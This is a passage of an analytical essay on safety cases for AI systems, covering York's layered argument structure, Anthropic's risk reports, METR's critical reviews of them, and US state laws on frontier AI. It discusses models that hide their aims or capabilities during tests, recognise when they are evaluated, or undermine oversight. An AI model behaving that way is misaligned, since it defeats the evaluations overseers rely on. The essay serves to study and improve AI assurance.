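| System | The whole system is safe enough, inside and outside its intended context | The car copes when snow starts | Staff notice and correct a wrong answer |
| Purpose-specific model | The model meets the safety requirements for its job | The detector rarely misses pedestrians | The adapted model rarely omits an allergy from a summary |
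| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities don't cause unacceptable outcomes | Needed only if the car uses such a model | The underlying model doesn't hide its behaviour during tests |

The ethics level uses four principles from medicine: justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy. One of its claims is that no group bears risk without benefit. UL 4600 leaves such questions out, so this level makes the case broader than the standard requires for a vehicle.

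The system level follows York's SACE guidance and turns hazards into requirements. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite service that detects wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the satellite service must identify 95% of the active fires in its images, locate each within 200 metres and report it within three hours of its start.

The purpose-specific level follows AMLAS and connects such requirements to how the model is trained. In one of York's examples, researchers trained software to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can be dangerous, and the software recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers changed the training objective to penalize large dose changes and adjusted the model's inputs, which reduced the figure to 8%. That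 is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so a safety case would have to explain why it is acceptable.

The general-purpose level is much less detailed and has nothing as specific as the dose example. For each capability, the developer argues either that it can't cause an unacceptable outcome or that something reduces the risk enough. Habli and colleagues adapted this pattern from earlier work on frontier AI and note that independent reviewers have yet to scrutinize such arguments.

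York's more useful contribution is to separate a model's capabilities from the context in which it is used. Habli and colleagues argue that a model can't cause harm on its own. Someone with hostile intentions also needs materials and an opportunity, so calling a model "safe" without specifying a context makes little sense. But they accept that some behaviours, such as hiding capabilities during tests or undermining oversight, are worrying in any context. They propose that developers first rule these out with high confidence, then assess safety once the context of use is known.

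This works well for the hospital, which can define its own context and use the developer's claims about the model much as a car maker uses a brake supplier's claims about its brakes. It works less well for a chatbot open to everyone, because the context then includes almost anything a person might ask. The BIG argument's structure accommodates this problem but does not solve it. Habli and colleagues also call for case studies of real systems, since each of their own examples illustrates only part of the structure.

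*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also applies established safety methods to frontier AI. Its case study covers both deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, and capabilities that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It makes sense to treat these together because a model that hides its aims may also hide its capabilities, which would undermine the evidence for an inability argument in another branch of the case.

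### What developers have published

Developers have mostly promised safety frameworks, which are companies' general plans for measuring and reducing the risks of their models. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case covers one system and must also justify the framework, for example by arguing that models below its thresholds are safe enough. According to Habli and colleagues, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2025, discusses using safety cases to show that the company has dealt with misuse. They also report that Anthropic used safety cases as a main way to carry out its Responsible Scaling Policy.

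Anthropic has since published several risk reports that resemble safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk that the company's models' own actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for a risk report every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

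The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment has eight main claims. One of them, in simpler words, looks like this:

- Claim: the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects them in all contexts and that Anthropic doesn't know about.
  - Sub-claim: experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that this is unlikely.
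  - Sub-claim: experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
  - Sub-claim: the training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
  - Sub-claim: the alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

This is a structured argument, but it works differently from the insulin pump's. The pump is safe only if its makers have dealt with every hazard, whereas these sub-claims are four reasons to believe the same thing. Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. These may not be, because a tendency in the models to recognise tests could have distorted both the assessment of the new models and Anthropic's experience with the old ones. Anthropic lists this tendency, called evaluation awareness, among the report's limitations. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Anthropic's own model,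 Claude, which does not count as an independent check.

Less public information is available about other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it was an outside assessment rather than a safety case by any of these companies.

### METR's review of the August report

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of the argument in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

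They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Rejecting much of an argument matters even when one agrees with its conclusion, because the reasons determine how long the conclusion will hold. If alignment training had made the models safe, the same training might work for the next ones, but if the models are safe because they can't do enough damage, each increase in capability weakens the safety case.

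METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May, when it found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. That section addresses whether models could speed up AI development so much that it becomes dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated that threshold since its previous report. An outside reviewer should examine the reasons for such a change, as with the threshold of a safety performance indicator.

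For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like" access. Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on the review before this change and worked without the wider access. Anthropic argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that outsiders could examine the material and publish their conclusions.

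This arrangement gives METR more information than an ordinary reader has, and it makes the findings public, which UL 4600 doesn't require. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the companies still decide how much access evaluators get. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI had accelerated its research. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence from their report, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

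### What a required list might contain

General-purpose models have no equivalent of UL 4600's prompt elements, but the published proposals and reports already contain many candidates for a list of required claims.

| Claim the developer would have to support | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The case defines unacceptable outcomes, and the risk of them is below a stated limit | Buhl and colleagues; Habli and colleagues |
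| Each dangerous capability either can't cause such an outcome or carries a sufficiently reduced risk | Habli and colleagues |
| The capability thresholds are low enough, and the evaluations measure what they are supposed to | Buhl and colleagues |
| The case allows for improvements that users or developers make after release | Buhl and colleagues |
| The model is unlikely to have strong capabilities that it conceals | Anthropic |
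| Hidden misalignment is unlikely, whether it appears everywhere or only in some contexts | Anthropic, in part |
| The analysis of how harm could happen is sufficient | Anthropic |
| Benefits and remaining risks are fairly distributed | Habli and colleagues |

The list is reasonably broad but not very deep. UL 4600 requires two particular error rates for perception, whereas a developer could support "the evaluations measure what they are supposed to" with almost any evidence. It would be useful to add a narrower claim about how often an evaluation detects a problem that researchers have deliberately put into a model. That would give assessors at least a rough estimate of *d*, although a deliberately introduced problem may be easier to find than a natural one.

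The claim that the analysis is sufficient deserves the most suspicion. It is equivalent to claiming that a hazard log is complete, but with much less experience to support it.

### What the state laws require

Three American states have laws on frontier AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to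 the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these duties amounts to a safety case. In a published framework, a company describes how it plans to manage risk, but it need not argue that the plan makes a particular model safe enough. California is stricter with driverless cars, whose makers need an accepted safety case to get a permit.

The Illinois audits could come closer, depending on what the auditors examine. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a weak one could pass easily. If they also ask whether the framework is good enough, they will need an argument to assess, and the developer would be the obvious one to write it.

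Buhl and colleagues suggest combining safety cases with simpler rules. Regulators could require safety cases only for the most advanced models, learn from those cases which practices work, and turn those practices into rules for later models of similar capability. This would limit the number of cases officials have to review, and the few companies that build frontier models can afford to write them.

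### Is the science ready?

Sceptics think the science is too immature to support safety cases for general-purpose AI. Researchers disagree about how much assurance existing techniques provide, and nobody fully understands how the models work internally. A long, well-organised document could therefore seem more rigorous than the evidence justifies. Buhl and colleagues warn that safety cases written under these conditions could be unreliable and biased, and that decision-makers could rely on them too much.

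They reply that developers should write safety cases anyway, because doing so will improve the methods, but that nobody should base decisions on the cases until the methods are more robust. Writing out the argument also shows which claims lack support. If a developer can't make an adequate case for a dangerous model, the sensible response is to withhold the model, not to stop writing safety cases.

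METR's October review supports the first part of this reply. Because Anthropic wrote down its argument, the reviewers could identify which parts they believed and say that the evidence against misalignment was inadequate. An informal assurance that the models were safe would have given them much less to criticise.

The second part works only if somebody can stop a release when the case is inadequate. The three state laws don't make a release depend on a safety case, and METR can't stop one. Anthropic's policy used to include commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't provide enough assurance, but version 3 dropped the unilateral ones. In an exchange reprinted by Mowshowitz, Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. So a developer can currently release a model even if its safety case shows that the science is too immature to justify the release.
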